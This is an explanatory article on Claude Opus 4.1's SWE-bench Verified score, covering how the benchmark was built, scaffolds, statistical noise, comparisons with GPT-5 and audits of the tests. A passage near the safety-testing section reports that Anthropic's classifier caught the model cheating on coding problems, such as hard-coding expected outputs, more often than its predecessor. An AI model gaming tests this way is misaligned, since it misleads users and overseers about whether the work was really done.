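# Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified (August 2025)

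## How SWE-bench Verified tests a model

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks for AI models, each based on a real bug report or change request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the project's code and has to edit the code to fix the problem. Automated tests then check whether the edit works, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, it reported a score of 74.5%, or about three in four tasks solved.

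### From GitHub to 500 tasks

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code and discuss changes to it. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature files a written report called an issue. A developer with a fix submits a proposed set of edits, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve. Careful developers also add tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. This process produces most of what a benchmark needs: a problem, the code as it stood at the time, a solution the maintainers accepted, and a way to check other solutions.

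Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept only pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, keeping the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing and nothing crashed during installation. That left 2,294 tasks. The projects average 438,000 lines of code across some 3,000 files, while the average issue is 195 words long, so much of the work is finding the few lines to change. Claude 2, the best model the team tried in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks, though it had to write each fix from files picked by a search program and couldn't run any code.

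Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the early failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a setting named `copy` had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. To solve the task, a model had to add a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on while discussing the pull request. The model could see neither that discussion nor the test, so it had almost no chance.

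OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore had people check the tasks. They recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set, with three developers rating each task independently. The reviewers scored, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. The harshest of the three ratings counted, and a task was removed if it scored 2 or higher on either question. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, many for both, and 68.3% were removed in total. OpenAI acknowledges that such a strict rule probably removed some sound tasks too.

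Roughly 540 tasks survived. OpenAI kept as many of the long ones as it could and filled the remaining places at random to reach 500. Its model GPT-4o, which had solved 16% of the original benchmark, solved 33.2% of the new one. Part of that jump came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose within individual difficulty bands, which is what one would expect if the reviewers had mostly removed impossible tasks and not merely hard ones. (They did not catch every faulty test, as later audits found.)

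### One task from start to finish

The task with the label django\_\_django-11099 is about as small as they come. Django is a framework for building websites, and part of it checks that a new username contains only permitted characters. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported a hole in that check. Django had two username validators, and both compared the name with this pattern:

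`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The pattern matches the start of the text, then one or more letters, digits, underscores or listed symbols, then the end of the text. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the very end, so a username with a newline after it passes validation. Grosse proposed `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead, because `\Z` matches only the true end, and said where in Django the two validators were.

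The model gets that text and Django's code from just before the fix. It does not get the edits the developers merged (the reference patch) or the accompanying tests.

Some issues contain the answer, which some researchers call a "solution leak" and count against the benchmark. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, disagree because people who report bugs to open-source projects often suggest a fix, and many projects ask them to. That seems right as a defence of the benchmark's realism, but some tasks therefore require less diagnosis than the phrase "fixing a real bug" might suggest.

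A language model on its own only produces text. To open a file or run a command, it needs software called a scaffold, which gives it instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. This cycle repeats until the model submits a patch. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) describes what two such systems of model and scaffold did with the username task. The description is based on summaries that another language model made from the public logs.

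System A first looked for `validators.py` in a folder that did not exist, then found the file elsewhere. It changed the pattern on lines 10 and 20, one for each validator. It wrote two scripts to reproduce the bug, but both crashed because Django's settings were missing. A third script tested the patterns on their own, and both now rejected a name with a trailing newline, so the model submitted its change. It never ran Django's own tests, and it left its three scripts in the project. The full log is almost 99,000 characters long.

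System B was tidier. It tried both the old and new patterns on names with and without a newline, then made the same two edits. Finally, it ran the 494 existing tests for Django's user-account code, and all of them passed.

Both systems had used Grosse's pattern. The reference patch, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces `$` with `\Z` on the same two lines but keeps the `^` at the front. Its developer explained in a comment on Grosse's ticket that `^` and `\A` do the same thing with Django's settings. The difference doesn't affect grading, because the benchmark's software applies the model's patch to the old code and runs the hidden tests without comparing the text of the two patches.

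These tests form two groups. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For this task, they check that the validators reject a username that ends in a newline. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it, which catches patches that fix one thing and break another. According to Brand and Denain, both groups come only from the test files that the original pull request changed. A later copy of the relevant file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, also tests Django's password rules, such as minimum length. Those tests are unrelated to newlines, but a careless edit could make them fail. In the original benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues counted a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task.

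A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that repairs the bug but breaks one unrelated check scores the same as a patch that does nothing. The tests do not assess style, so System A's leftover scripts would not affect its result unless they made a test fail. Johnson and Helm do not report whether either patch passed, but there is little reason to think that either one failed, because the new pattern behaves just like the developers' own.

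Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 percentage points. A score of 74.5% equals 372.5 tasks, which no single run over the full set can produce, so Anthropic's figure looks like an average over several runs.

### Scaffolds and attempts

A model cannot attempt these tasks without a scaffold, so a score on SWE-bench Verified reflects both. Anthropic described the deliberately simple scaffold it built for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 49%. The scaffold had a prompt with a suggested approach, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. Small design choices still mattered. For example, the editing tool replaced a passage only if the text the model quoted occurred exactly once in the file; otherwise the model got an error message and could try again. In Anthropic's example run, the model took 12 steps before submitting, but some tasks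 took more than 100.

The wording of the prompt can also matter. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Brand and Denain's report, runs the benchmark itself, and its prompt tells the model not to modify the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that this is because the project's own tests will grade the code. If a model renamed a function and updated the visible tests to match, its code might be sensible and still fail, because the hidden tests would still use the old name.

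Brand and Denain list cases in which the scaffold substantially changed a model's score. Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2% when it moved from one public scaffold to another. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model, but the same model got 33% with Epoch AI's tools. Brand and Denain conclude that scaffolds matter as much as models. That may be too strong, at least for later models, because in July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that a scaffold of just 100 lines of Python had reached 65%. Still, Claude 3.7's gain of about eight points is far larger than the 0.4-point difference between the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI announced for their new models in August 2025.

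Scores also differ in how many attempts the system makes at each task. For a single-attempt score, the model produces one finished patch per task, though it can edit, run and re-edit the code as often as the scaffold allows. For a multi-attempt score, the system produces several candidate patches and selects one to submit, without access to the hidden tests. The extra attempts can raise the score considerably. In the leaderboard results that Johnson and Helm reproduce, Skywork-SWE-32B scored 38.0% in its ordinary entry and 47.0% in an entry that chose the best of eight patches.

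Both kinds of score are legitimate, but they measure different things. SWE-bench says its public leaderboard lists everything from simple loops around a model to systems that make several attempts and review them. Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-attempt score, because it is closer to what a programmer gets from a tool such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Multiple attempts also cost more.

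### What the 500 tasks contain

Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, which come from 12 projects. Django, sympy (symbolic mathematics), sphinx (documentation), matplotlib (charts) and scikit-learn together account for over 80% of the benchmark, by Brand and Denain's count, while the five smallest projects contribute about 8%. A model that is good at Django therefore has a large advantage. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour).

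Most of the fixes are small. During the 2024 review, OpenAI's developers estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer who knew the project. They put 39% of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes, and the reference patches for those tasks change five lines on average. They put another 52% at 15 minutes to an hour (14 lines on average) and about 8% at one to four hours (50 lines on average). Only three tasks got an estimate of more than four hours. The average reference patch in the original benchmark changed 32.8 lines, though a few very large patches raise that average, the largest of which changed 5,888 lines.

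This tilt comes from how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks. A pull request that resolves a reported issue and includes its own tests is likely to be a contained bug fix. Reviewers then removed issues with vague descriptions, including some that a developer could have handled after asking a few questions. Brand and Denain point out that engineers spend much of their time on requests like these and on designing new features, which the benchmark rarely tests.

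The time estimates may be too low. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix six of the tasks. The four estimated to take less than 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are only about 1% of the benchmark, and Brand and Denain caution that METR did not specify how familiar its engineers were with the projects. The estimates assumed an engineer who already knew the code, and someone new to Django could easily spend an hour finding the two lines that need changing.

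## Anthropic's 74.5%, OpenAI's 74.9% and the sense in which there was a record

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, while the industry was waiting for GPT-5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases More Powerful AI Model Ahead of GPT-5 Launch* (2025) attributed the release partly to Anthropic's shift towards releasing incremental updates as well as larger ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.1 in Dueling Releases With OpenAI* quotes Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, as saying of the coming rival that "we can focus on what we have". OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, and it scored 0.4 points higher than Opus 4.1.

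### What the two companies reported

*Claude Opus 4.1* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the conditions behind the 74.5% in a short appendix. The model attempted all 500 tasks with the two tools from Anthropic's earlier scaffold, a command line and a file editor. Anthropic had dropped a third tool, for planning, that it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also turned off extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. This probably didn't lower the reported score, because Anthropic's policy was to report the higher of the results with and without extended thinking.

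OpenAI measured its score differently. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reports 74.9% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, on 477 of the 500 tasks. The model also got a short extra prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. OpenAI tried the same prompt on o3, its earlier reasoning model, and saw no benefit. o3 scored 69.1%, and GPT-5 beat it with 22% fewer output tokens (the small units of text a model produces) and 45% fewer tool calls.

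The two headline scores come from different prompts, reasoning settings and sets of tasks, so the 0.4-point gap between them is very weak evidence about which model fixes bugs better.

### The mark that Opus 4.1 beat

The table lists the single-attempt scores that the two companies announced for their own models. The May figures for Claude come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, and the last two scores appear in Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's announcements.

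| Announced | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 62.3% |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 69.1% |
| May 2025 | codex-1 | OpenAI | 72.1% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 72.5% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 72.7% |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.5% |
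| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 74.9% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% |

OpenAI had also shown a higher figure for o3 before releasing it. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* reports 71.7% for the December 2024 preview, 22.8 points above o1, the model before it. The version released to customers in April scored 2.6 points lower.

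The score to beat in August was 72.7%, set by Sonnet 4, Anthropic's own mid-range model, at a fifth of the price of Opus. Opus 4.1 passed it by 1.8 points. Some press reports compared Opus 4.1 with o3 instead. McKay wrote in *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1* that o3 had held the top spot since April, which would make the gain 5.4 points. But both Claude 4 models and codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for software engineering, had been ahead of o3 since May.

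### Was it a record?

Anthropic's announcement claims only that the model "advances our state-of-the-art coding performance". Opus 4.1 did set a record if that means the highest single-attempt score a developer had reported for its own model. The record lasted two days if OpenAI's score on 477 tasks can be compared with Anthropic's on 500, and until September if it can't.

Opus 4.1's 74.5% was not a record among all published results, since Anthropic had reported higher scores in May. Opus 4 had scored 79.4% and Sonnet 4 had scored 80.2% in a multi-attempt setup, where another model picked the most promising of several patches. Opus 4.1's score in August was 5.7 points below Sonnet 4's. No Claude model in the table passed 80.2% with a single attempt until Opus 4.5 in November.

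ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was ahead too. *Trae Agent* (2025), a technical report on its coding system, gives a score of 75.2% and first place on the official leaderboard in July. This was another multi-attempt score. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), the leaderboard entry used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the model that Opus 4.1 replaced.

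An earlier version of *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) records that a small company called Refact.ai reached 74.4% on the leaderboard in June. Its system made one attempt per task, using Sonnet 4 with some help from OpenAI's o4-mini, and solved 372 of the 500 tasks. Opus 4.1 averaged 372.5, so if outside companies' systems count, it beat the previous single-attempt record by half a task.

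By 18 September, EPAM, a software services company, led the leaderboard with 76.8% from a system built on Sonnet 4. Martinez and Franch give only August 2025 as the entry's date, so it may have come before or after Opus 4.1.

A defender of the record could argue that ByteDance and Refact.ai were competing with products built around other companies' models, while Anthropic's figure is about the model itself. I wouldn't dismiss this argument, because a plain scaffold with two tools leaves more of the work to the model, which makes a rise in the score easier to credit to the model.

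Refact.ai's result fits the same point, since a more elaborate scaffold lifted the cheaper Sonnet 4 to within half a task of Opus 4.1's score.

### Half a task and 23 missing ones

The two-point gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 equals ten tasks. Like Anthropic's 74.5%, OpenAI's 74.9% cannot come from a single run, because solving 357 of OpenAI's 477 tasks rounds to 74.8% and solving 358 rounds to 75.1%. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs too.

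Results for one model can also differ between reports. Anthropic's best entry for Opus 4 on the official leaderboard is 73.2%, or 366 tasks, while the company announced 72.5%, an average of 362.5 tasks. The 0.7-point difference is about a third of the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, though the two setups may not have been identical.

OpenAI's omission of 23 tasks is a larger source of doubt, and the company explains it in two slightly different ways. A note under its chart says that the solutions to these tasks "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", while a footnote further down says that the problems "could not run" there. The first describes tests that sometimes fail and the second describes tests that never start, but both attribute the problem to OpenAI's infrastructure rather than to GPT-5.

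There is little reason to suspect that OpenAI left out 23 tasks to raise GPT-5's score. It published the names of all 23, and had already used a fixed subset of 477 tasks when it released o3 and o4-mini in April. Anthropic had noted the difference in task sets in a footnote to its Claude 4 results in May, and repeated the footnote in August. Anthropic had also made a similar cut itself when it reported results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 489 tasks that worked on its own systems.

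The 23 tasks are not a cross-section of the benchmark, however. Seven come from matplotlib and only two from Django, which supplies almost half of the full set. Nobody can assume that GPT-5 would have solved them at its usual rate, so the safe approach is to work out the extremes:

- If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score on the full set would be 357.3 / 500, or about 71.5%.
- If it had solved all 23, its score would be 380.3 / 500, or about 76.1%.

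Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies between the two. To match it, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 missing tasks, or two in three. At its usual rate it would have solved 17. OpenAI would therefore keep its lead if the missing tasks were about as hard for GPT-5 as the rest, but lose it if they were somewhat harder. The bottom of the range is unlikely, because GPT-5 would have had to fail all 23 despite solving three in four of the other tasks.

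### How much could be chance

Even with identical tasks, small gaps between models can come from luck in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. If the 500 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of a 74.5% score is:

√(0.745 × 0.255 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

Opus 4.1 could easily have scored two points higher or lower on another 500 tasks from the same pool. If two models were tested on separate samples, the error in the difference between their scores would be about 2.8 points, which is larger than both the two-point gain over Opus 4 and the 0.4-point gap to GPT-5. Averaging over more runs does not reduce this error, because every run uses the same tasks.

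That calculation is too pessimistic for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, because both were tested on the same tasks. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed help show which is better, and the total scores don't show how many there were.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each model made one run and that they disagreed on 20 tasks. A ten-task lead means that Opus 4.1 alone solved 15 of them and Opus 4 alone solved five. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 25 tries, so the lead would be fair evidence of progress. If they had disagreed on 100 tasks instead, the same lead would be a split of 55 to 45. Equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided more than one time in three, so the lead would be hardly any evidence of progress.

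Telling these cases apart requires a list of the tasks each model solved, which neither company's announcement includes. The second case may be nearer the truth. *Trae Agent* reports that when a model repeats the benchmark, its overall score stays stable but the set of tasks it solves changes. With ten patches per task, counting only the tasks where all ten passed cut the score by 27% on average. Those tests used older models, with settings that encouraged varied answers, so the figure for Opus 4.1 could be lower. Still, if the tasks a model solves often change between runs, they will often differ from the tasks its successor solves.

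### A small update by Anthropic's own account

Anthropic did not present Opus 4.1 as a major advance, and in its announcement it promised "substantially larger improvements" within weeks. Trabucchi called the model an incremental update in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1 while the market awaits GPT-5*. Most of the other benchmark scores in the announcement rose slightly, and one, for simulated airline customer service, fell. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1* gives the model 145 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 143 for an Anthropic model from May, and ranks it sixth of the 133 models Epoch tracked at the time of release.

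Windsurf, a customer that makes coding software, told Anthropic that Opus 4.1's gain on Windsurf's own test of junior developers' work was about as large as the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4. On SWE-bench Verified, that earlier gain was 10.4 points, while Opus 4.1's was two. Windsurf's test may capture something that SWE-bench Verified misses, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote and published no data from the test.

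The size of the update also determined how much safety testing Anthropic had to do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, requires a full round of tests if a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that had them. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) says a model meets that standard if its gain on automated tests in risky areas corresponds to at least four times the effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. A model also meets it after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition and voluntarily ran a smaller set of automated tests.

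Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, up from 16 for Opus 4, but did worse than Opus 4 on five of the six AI research tasks that Anthropic reports. Its best speed-up of a piece of low-level code, for example, fell from about 73 times to 58 times. On the sixth task, writing a compiler, it passed more of the basic tests but fewer of the advanced ones. Anthropic describes these scores, which measure autonomous work, as slightly lower "in a few cases" and attributes the declines to normal fluctuation. Luck plays a large part in several of the figures because they are the best of a number of trials.

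Opus 4.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on coding, but Anthropic also caught it cheating more often. On programming problems where models are prone to cheat, for instance by writing code that outputs the expected answer without solving the problem, Anthropic's classifier detected cheating 12% of the time for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the new model might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

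The safety tests also included 42 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, to help check whether a model can handle a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software jobs alone. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 of them (44%), below the threshold of 21 (50%). Opus 4 averaged 16.6. If these averages also held in the runs behind the headline scores, Opus 4.1 solved about 77% of the other 458 tasks, and fewer than two of the ten tasks it gained over Opus 4 were hard ones.

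## Independent tests of the same models under one setup

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models differently, so running the models in one scaffold is a useful check on their August figures. Three outside groups did this in 2025, each using one scaffold for all the models it tested. Their scores were well below the developers' figures, and they disagreed about which model ranked first.

### Three runs and their results

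The benchmark's own team published the first of these tests on 8 August, a day after GPT-5's release (SWE-bench, 2025). It ran all 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, its own minimal scaffold, which gives a model only a command line. Each model could take up to 250 steps and spend up to $3 on a task. Opus 4.1, released three days earlier, was not included. Claude Opus 4 led with 67.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 65.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 64.8%, one task behind. The percentages come from *SWE-ABS* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark's tests that reprints the team's leaderboard. The price of GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, impressed the team most. It scored 59.8% for $18 in total, less than a fifth of what GPT-5 cost.

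Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, used an older and larger scaffold called SWE-agent, which has separate tools for opening, searching and editing files. Its *SWE-bench Benchmark* covers 13 models on all 500 tasks, with a limit of 150 steps. GPT-5 ranked first in August with 68.8%, 3.8 points ahead of Sonnet 4 without extended thinking. The *SWE-bench Benchmark* mentions no Opus model, and it reports times of about 39 minutes for GPT-5 and seven for Sonnet 4, but no costs.

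Only a group led from Princeton University tested Opus 4.1. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, also used SWE-agent, but on a random subset of 50 tasks to save money. Opus 4.1 solved 54% of them for $1,790. The group's leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, later listed an average score of 61% and an average cost of $1,351 over two runs. The scores were seven points either side of the average, so the second run must have reached 68%. GPT-5, at medium reasoning, scored 46% for $163. These costs leave out the discount for text that a model has already processed, so the real bills were probably lower.

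| Model | SWE-bench team (500 tasks) | Vals AI (500 tasks) | Princeton (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | – | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 65.0% | – |
| o3 | 58.4% | 49.8% | 46% |

### Why the rankings disagree

GPT-5 came first at Vals AI, and Opus 4 came first in the SWE-bench team's run. These results are compatible because Vals AI lists no score for Opus 4. The two runs do disagree about GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, which were level in one and 19 tasks apart in the other.

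Sonnet 4 scored almost the same in SWE-agent and the minimal scaffold. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher in SWE-agent, while o3 scored 8.6 points lower. Reasoning effort probably doesn't explain GPT-5's gain, since both groups left the model at its default setting. The remaining explanations are the tools, the limits and luck. If the two GPT-5 runs had used separate samples of tasks, the standard error of a 3.8-point gap would be about three points, so luck could account for a good part of the gain.

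Princeton's result is much noisier. Each of its 50 tasks is worth two points, and the standard error of a 61% score is about seven points. Opus 4.1 solved 27 tasks in one run and 34 in the other, with the same scaffold. GPT-5 also finished below o4-mini, which scored 54% on its low reasoning setting, but o4-mini is an older and cheaper OpenAI model and is unlikely to be more capable. For the same reasons, Opus 4.1's 15-point lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence that it is the better model.

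Kapoor and colleagues also ran the 50 tasks in a second scaffold, designed for use across several benchmarks. Opus 4.1 fell from 54% in the first scaffold to 42%, GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, and o3 from 46% to zero in a run that cost $586. Since o3 had fixed 23 bugs in the first scaffold, it was probably incompatible with the second. Someone who saw only the second set of results would think Opus 4.1 was more than three times as good as GPT-5.

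### How a scaffold changes a score

The SWE-bench team published the code of mini-SWE-agent, and it is short enough to follow:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and the issue.
2. The model replies with its reasoning and exactly one command. If it gives two commands or none, it gets an error message and has used up a step.
3. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output. If the output is 10,000 characters or longer, the model sees only the first and last 5,000.
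4. The model reads the whole conversation so far and chooses its next command. This continues until it issues a special command that submits the patch.

A different choice at any of these points can change which tasks a model solves.

SWE-agent shows a file 100 lines at a time, so a model is less likely to be overwhelmed by too much text, and its editing tool checks the code for mistakes. But the model has to call these tools in the right format. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't, and then failed the task regardless of what they knew about the bug. This may partly explain the low score of DeepSeek's R1-0528 with Epoch AI's tools. DeepSeek got its own, much higher figure with Agentless, a scaffold that asks for many one-shot edits and picks the best, so the model had less need to use tools.

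Developers also tune their models to some scaffolds more than others. Epoch AI now supplies two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's.

The mini-SWE-agent prompt recommends that the model find the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the bug, fix the code, rerun the script and test edge cases, in that order. This should help a model that would otherwise submit its first idea, but do little for one that already works this way.

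The SWE-bench team found that GPT-5 gained little after about 30 steps, whereas Sonnet 4 kept solving more tasks until about step 100. With a limit of 50 steps, GPT-5 would probably have beaten Sonnet 4 clearly instead of by one task. A spending limit also favours cheaper models. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and GPT-5 cost $1.25, so a $3 limit allowed GPT-5 twelve times as many input tokens. Opus 4, which had the same price as Opus 4.1, led the team's run despite this disadvantage.

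Scores also depend on what happens when a model reaches a limit. In mini-SWE-agent, the run ends without a patch, even if the model has already fixed the bug and was only checking its work. Epoch AI instead makes the model submit the code as it stands. It also sets high limits of two million tokens of new text and 20 million of reused text per task, and tells the model after each turn how much it has left. Token use climbs quickly in long runs because the model rereads the conversation at every step.

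**Selection among attempts.** A scaffold can also run the whole loop several times and submit the best result. ByteDance's *Trae Agent* does this in three stages. It generates candidate patches, then removes duplicates and any that break the project's existing tests. Another agent with access to the code then compares the remaining patches and selects one.

Anthropic's "high compute" method, which used multiple attempts to get its higher scores in May, also discards patches that break visible tests before a scoring model chooses from the rest. Selection works because a model that fails a task once may solve it on another try, but it can't help when every candidate is wrong, and a poor selector may reject a correct one.

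Claude 3.7 Sonnet's eight-point gain from a custom scaffold came from this high-compute method, so it mostly reflects extra attempts rather than better tools or prompts. Anthropic also computed the higher figure on 489 tasks instead of 500. With the same number of tasks solved, 62.3% of 500 becomes 63.7% of 489, so the smaller task set accounts for more than a point of the gain.

### Scores that rose while the models stayed the same

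On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, its token limits and the environments that run the code. It then re-evaluated key models, and their scores improved significantly. None of the improvement came from the models, but nobody can say how much each change contributed because Epoch made them together. Epoch now leaves the older results out of its default chart.

In a separate article on why benchmark scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI estimates that changing the scaffold alone moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The leaderboard that *SWE-ABS* reprints fits the GPT-5 estimate. GPT-5 scored 65.0% in mini-SWE-agent, 71.8% in the open-source coding agent OpenHands, and 74.4% in a system called Prometheus.

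Even two simple scaffolds can give different results. Opus 4's leaderboard entry with Anthropic's two tools is 5.6 points higher than its mini-SWE-agent score, and Sonnet 4's is 7.6 points higher. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the first and second versions of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable either. The first version extracted commands from the model's text, while the second uses the model's built-in tool calling.

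The programming interface used to connect to a model can affect its score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported gains of up to three points on SWE-bench Verified when developers used its newer interface, more than the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1.

### Tuned scaffolds or a common one

The case for testing models with tuned scaffolds is that people use them. A programmer who pays for Claude gets it inside Claude Code or a similar product, with tools and prompts the developer has adapted to the model. A test in a bare command line can miss abilities the programmer would get from that product. Epoch AI accepts this and says that measuring the best AI can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. It added Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, to its own tests the day after the February upgrade.

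A company can tune a scaffold to the benchmark as well as to the model, and the gains may not carry over to other code. The SWE-bench team uses a minimal setup to make models easier to compare, and says it does not adjust the setup to raise scores. Vals AI acknowledged that a better scaffold might exist for any given model, but used the same one for all of them to be fair. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, notes that using the same prompt for every model is fair but does not measure the quality of each company's own scaffold.

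A shared scaffold is the better way to test whether Opus 4.1 was a better model than GPT-5, but it can still favor some models over others. SWE-agent suited GPT-5 but hurt o3, and Princeton's general-purpose scaffold hurt OpenAI's models far more than Anthropic's. A lead in several shared scaffolds would be much stronger evidence than a lead in one, but no group ran both Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 on all 500 tasks in even one such scaffold.

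### SWE-bench Pro

In September 2025, Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, released SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which they compared the two models. Its tasks come from larger code changes in several programming languages, with reference patches that average more than 100 lines across about four files. The researchers chose public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them, and bought private code from start-ups for a separate set of tasks.

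GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public tasks and Opus 4.1 scored 22.7%, a difference of about four tasks out of 731. Opus 4.1 scored higher on the private code, with 17.8% to GPT-5's 14.9%.

Codesota's page on SWE-bench attributes the fall in scores, from above 70% to about 23%, to contamination controls and held-out tasks. The 23% scores come from the public tasks, not the held-out ones. Contamination may well have played a part, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the new tasks were also much bigger than the old ones, most of which need only a few changed lines.

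Neil Chowdhury, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on SWE-bench Verified, raised a different objection. He pointed out that GPT-5 had submitted no answer for 63.1% of the tasks. It was right on about 63% of the tasks it did answer, compared with 31% for Opus 4.1. These figures are consistent, since 63% of the 36.9% it answered is about 23% of all tasks.

Chowdhury's point is good, because a missing answer may result from a step limit or a formatting problem rather than a bug the model couldn't fix. But 63% is too high an estimate of what GPT-5 could do, because the tasks it finished were probably easier than the ones it didn't. The unfinished tasks also matter to people who would use the model for programming.

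Later tests support the suspicion that the scaffold had lowered GPT-5's score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, with Terminus-2, a scaffold that provides only a terminal. GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus-2, a gap about 40 times as large as its original lead over Opus 4.1.

The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, which scored 54.7% in Codex CLI and 50.5% in Terminus-2. Its two smaller versions still gained 12 and 15 points from Codex CLI, which fits Epoch AI's view that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the bare terminal, higher than the 53.4% in the company's own report.

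## What audits of the tests and review by maintainers found

The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 left some faulty tests in place, and later audits differ on how many. Some of these tests reject correct patches, no matter how good the scaffold is, and others accept incorrect ones, so the score on a given task can be too low or too high.

### Tests that reject good patches

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that five of the best systems on the leaderboard had all failed to solve. In 14 of the 40, they judged the issue too unclear or the tests too restrictive. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They reached the 10% figure by assuming that flaws are just as common among tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved.

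Brand and Denain were deliberately strict. For instance, they counted one task as invalid because the issue reported a bug with negative hours, while the tests also checked negative minutes. A careful programmer might well have checked the minutes too.

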